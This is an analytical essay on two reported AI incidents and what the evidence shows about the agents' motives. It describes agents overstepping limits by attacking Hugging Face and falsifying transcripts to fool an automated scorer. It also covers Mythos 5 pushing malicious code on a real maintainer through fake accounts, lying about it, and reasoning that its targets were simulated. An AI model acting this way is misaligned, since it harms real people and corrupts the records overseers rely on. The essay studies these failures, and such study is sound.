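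An observer who knew this, but didn't know what the agents believed, would badly misread their motives. Suppose that submitting a flag takes an agent 1 unit of effort and joining the campaign takes 10. If the agent wants to pass the test, joining the campaign takes 9 more units of effort than it needs to spend. With β at 1, inverse planning makes joining the campaign about 8,100 times less probable than submitting a flag. The observer would look for a goal that the campaign serves better, and might well conclude that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face or gain control of its systems.

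Given what the agents believed, submitting the flag could not earn them a pass, so the campaign may have been the easiest way left to get one. If so, the goal of passing the test readily explains the campaign. Like the intruder who misread the servicing schedule, the agents made a sensible plan based on false beliefs.

Attributing a false belief to agents to rescue a theory about their motives is usually suspicious, but here there is evidence besides the attack that the agents held the belief. They called one another "poisoned" if they had seen a flag by the forbidden route, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. That warning would be pointless unless they thought looking could make them fail the test. The belief also had an ordinary source in the benchmark's paper, so an observer needn't suppose that strange reasoning led to it.

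The agents' false belief about how OpenAI would mark them explains why they attacked, but it doesn't make the attack an honest mistake. Their instructions clearly allowed only the specified flaw. The agents understood this rule, discussed it at length and worked hard to get round it.

### A record its subjects could alter

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many wanted to change what the transcripts showed. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in doing so. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96, or roughly 7%, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

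The transcript is partly the agent's own testimony. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering, it said it wanted to fool the automated scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the motive, but a false entry misleads a human reader just as much, even if it was meant for the scorer.

The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none, though they say they can't rule them out. How reassuring this is depends on how good the search was. If it had a one in five chance of catching each subtle change, it would miss all of them about half the time if there were three, and about 11% of the time if there were ten. These figures assume that catching one change is independent of catching another. If the agents had all used the same hard-to-detect method, the search could easily have missed every case.

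The investigators could also check the transcripts against the messages on the board, which were stored separately. They chose 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A forged transcript would have had to agree with messages that other agents had read and answered. But most transcripts had small gaps, and both sets of records came from OpenAI.

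Who selects the records matters as much for transcripts as for the guard's story about the burglar. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the agents in them were bound to look preoccupied with intruding. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators revised their report substantially.

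Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The seven questions they had agreed on with the company left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigation therefore does not rule out habit as a rival explanation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training had rewarded this, the agents may have used a board in July without working out that it would help them.

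About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query, so they couldn't rerun the agents under changed conditions, as model forensics requires. The obvious experiment would have been to tell the model that nobody would check its transcript and see whether it still showed interest in Hugging Face. Without that experiment, the records are the only evidence for the scorer motive.

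OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which decisions it affected.

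The most important limit on inferring motives is that people read only a small part of the record. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which would tend to make that agent's motives seem more reasonable than they were. The investigators also can't exclude the possibility that it lied to them. The finding that agents joined in to help their peers is more vulnerable to this bias than the finding that they had the flags before the attack, which people can check against the messages on the board.

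In November 2026, accusers claimed that Anthropic's model Claude secretly sabotages users' work. The chain of events they described included an audit that explicitly asked for signs of sabotage. Such a request can produce reports of sabotage where there is none, so the audit would be good evidence only if the same request found nothing in work that nobody had sabotaged.

### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

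In the other July incident, the belief in question was about people. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, refused.

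AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

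There is little doubt about the model's aim. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model first tried the intended methods for the challenge. When they failed, it wrongly concluded that the outside project belonged to the system it had to break into. Anthropic found that the model stayed focused on its assigned task throughout and wasn't pursuing goals of its own.

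Mythos 5 also intended to deceive the maintainer, by Duff's test of failure, because its plan would have failed if the maintainer had seen through the fake accounts. But if the model took the maintainer for a character in the test, it did not intend to deceive a *real person*, as with Smith's plank.

The agent's behaviour towards the maintainer doesn't show whether it believed the maintainer was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, and later claimed to have corrected an innocent mistake. These lies are consistent with guilty knowledge, but also with a belief that it was playing a game, because lying to a character is useful whether or not there is a real person behind it. The deception, however elaborate, is therefore about as likely under one belief as the other.

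At one point in its reasoning text, the agent wrote that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

Sometimes the people running the test cause a mistake like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems. The instructions in those cases described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In AISI's test, the connection was deliberate and the agent had judged GitHub to be real, so the setup is harder to blame for the agent's conclusion about the developers.

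### Told that the target was real

Anthropic and AISI both tried to separate Mythos 5's belief from its aim by rerunning the model with different information. If it attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, telling it the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

Anthropic restarted the model from a point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, while the rates for three other models under similar conditions ranged from 0% to 13%. Because the conditions were similar, they alone can't explain the difference. The 83% rate isn't the risk in an ordinary run, because the replays started when the original agent was close to attacking. Only 9 of the 43 full runs, or 21%, included any unsanctioned action.

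In other replays, Anthropic added information to the model's notes or surroundings. The table shows the results that Infobae attributes to Anthropic. The second row is converted from the share of replays in which the model gave up.

| Point in the replay | No added warning | Told that real people were involved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 83% began it | 13% began it |
| Attack under way | 98% continued | 95% continued |

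The first row suggests that the belief mattered. A model that didn't care whether it harmed real people should have attacked about as often after the warning as before it. But a warning that an action could harm real people also sounds like a hint not to do it, and the model may have been responding to the hint. A useful comparison would be an equally stern warning about something harmless, such as wasted computing time.

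The second row is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because by then the model had the information that would correct the mistake and almost always carried on. The gap between 98% and 95% means little without a large number of replays, since chance could easily produce it with 100 of each.

Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its approach as sound because of its own progress notes, and it stopped responding to signs of harm. On this account, the agent was like a detective working only from a summary by someone already convinced of the theory. The pattern also resembles the behavior of the heavily trained rats, which pressed the lever whether or not they wanted the food.

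According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers running AISI's replays gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. This seems to conflict with the drop from 83% to 13%, but a summary of past actions may put the model in much the same position as an attack that has already begun. If so, AISI's result belongs with Anthropic's second row. The comparison is loose because the two organisations also worded their warnings differently and used different replays.

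### A belief that suits the plan

AISI's researchers sometimes asked the model a question instead of letting it continue. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The question was asked in separate replays, so the result shows only that the model could work out the answer from the information it had. It doesn't show the model admitting the harm and then going ahead, and the model may not have been thinking about the harm when it acted.

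When left to continue, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express reports that AISI describes this as *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on with its approach. On this view, the aim partly produced the belief, so the attack can't simply be attributed to one or the other.

The direction of the errors supports this inference. According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 never gave a faulty argument that its targets were real. An honest but careless reasoner should sometimes make that mistake too.

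An innocent explanation for one-sided errors is that a model that has spent much of its existence in tests may expect everyone it meets to be simulated. But Infobae reports that in the original incident the model described other users in the same conversation as real people while treating the maintainers as part of the simulation. A general expectation would have covered both groups. This is only one transcript, but details like this help separate the two explanations.

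A more awkward problem is that the people in AISI's replays were in fact simulated. The model may have had bad reasons for thinking so, but it was right, and the evidence the researchers added was false. A model that noticed this would have been right to ignore the warnings. That could explain why the warnings had so little effect, though it fits poorly with the model's statements, when asked, that real people would be harmed. It doesn't excuse the original attack, in which the maintainer was real.

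The same problem affects the comparison with later models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have been more aware of being tested.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because the claim is almost as likely when a model is rationalising as when it is honestly mistaken. If the claim appears in 80% of cases of rationalisation and 90% of cases of honest mistake, it raises the odds of an honest mistake by a factor of only about 1.1.

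A better test would make the opposite belief, that the people are real, convenient for the model. Researchers could give the model a task it can finish only if the people it deals with are real, such as collecting opinions from human volunteers, and fill the test with obviously simulated people. If the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish, it should start producing bad arguments that these people are real. AISI saw no errors in that direction, but in its replays such an error would only have hindered the model.
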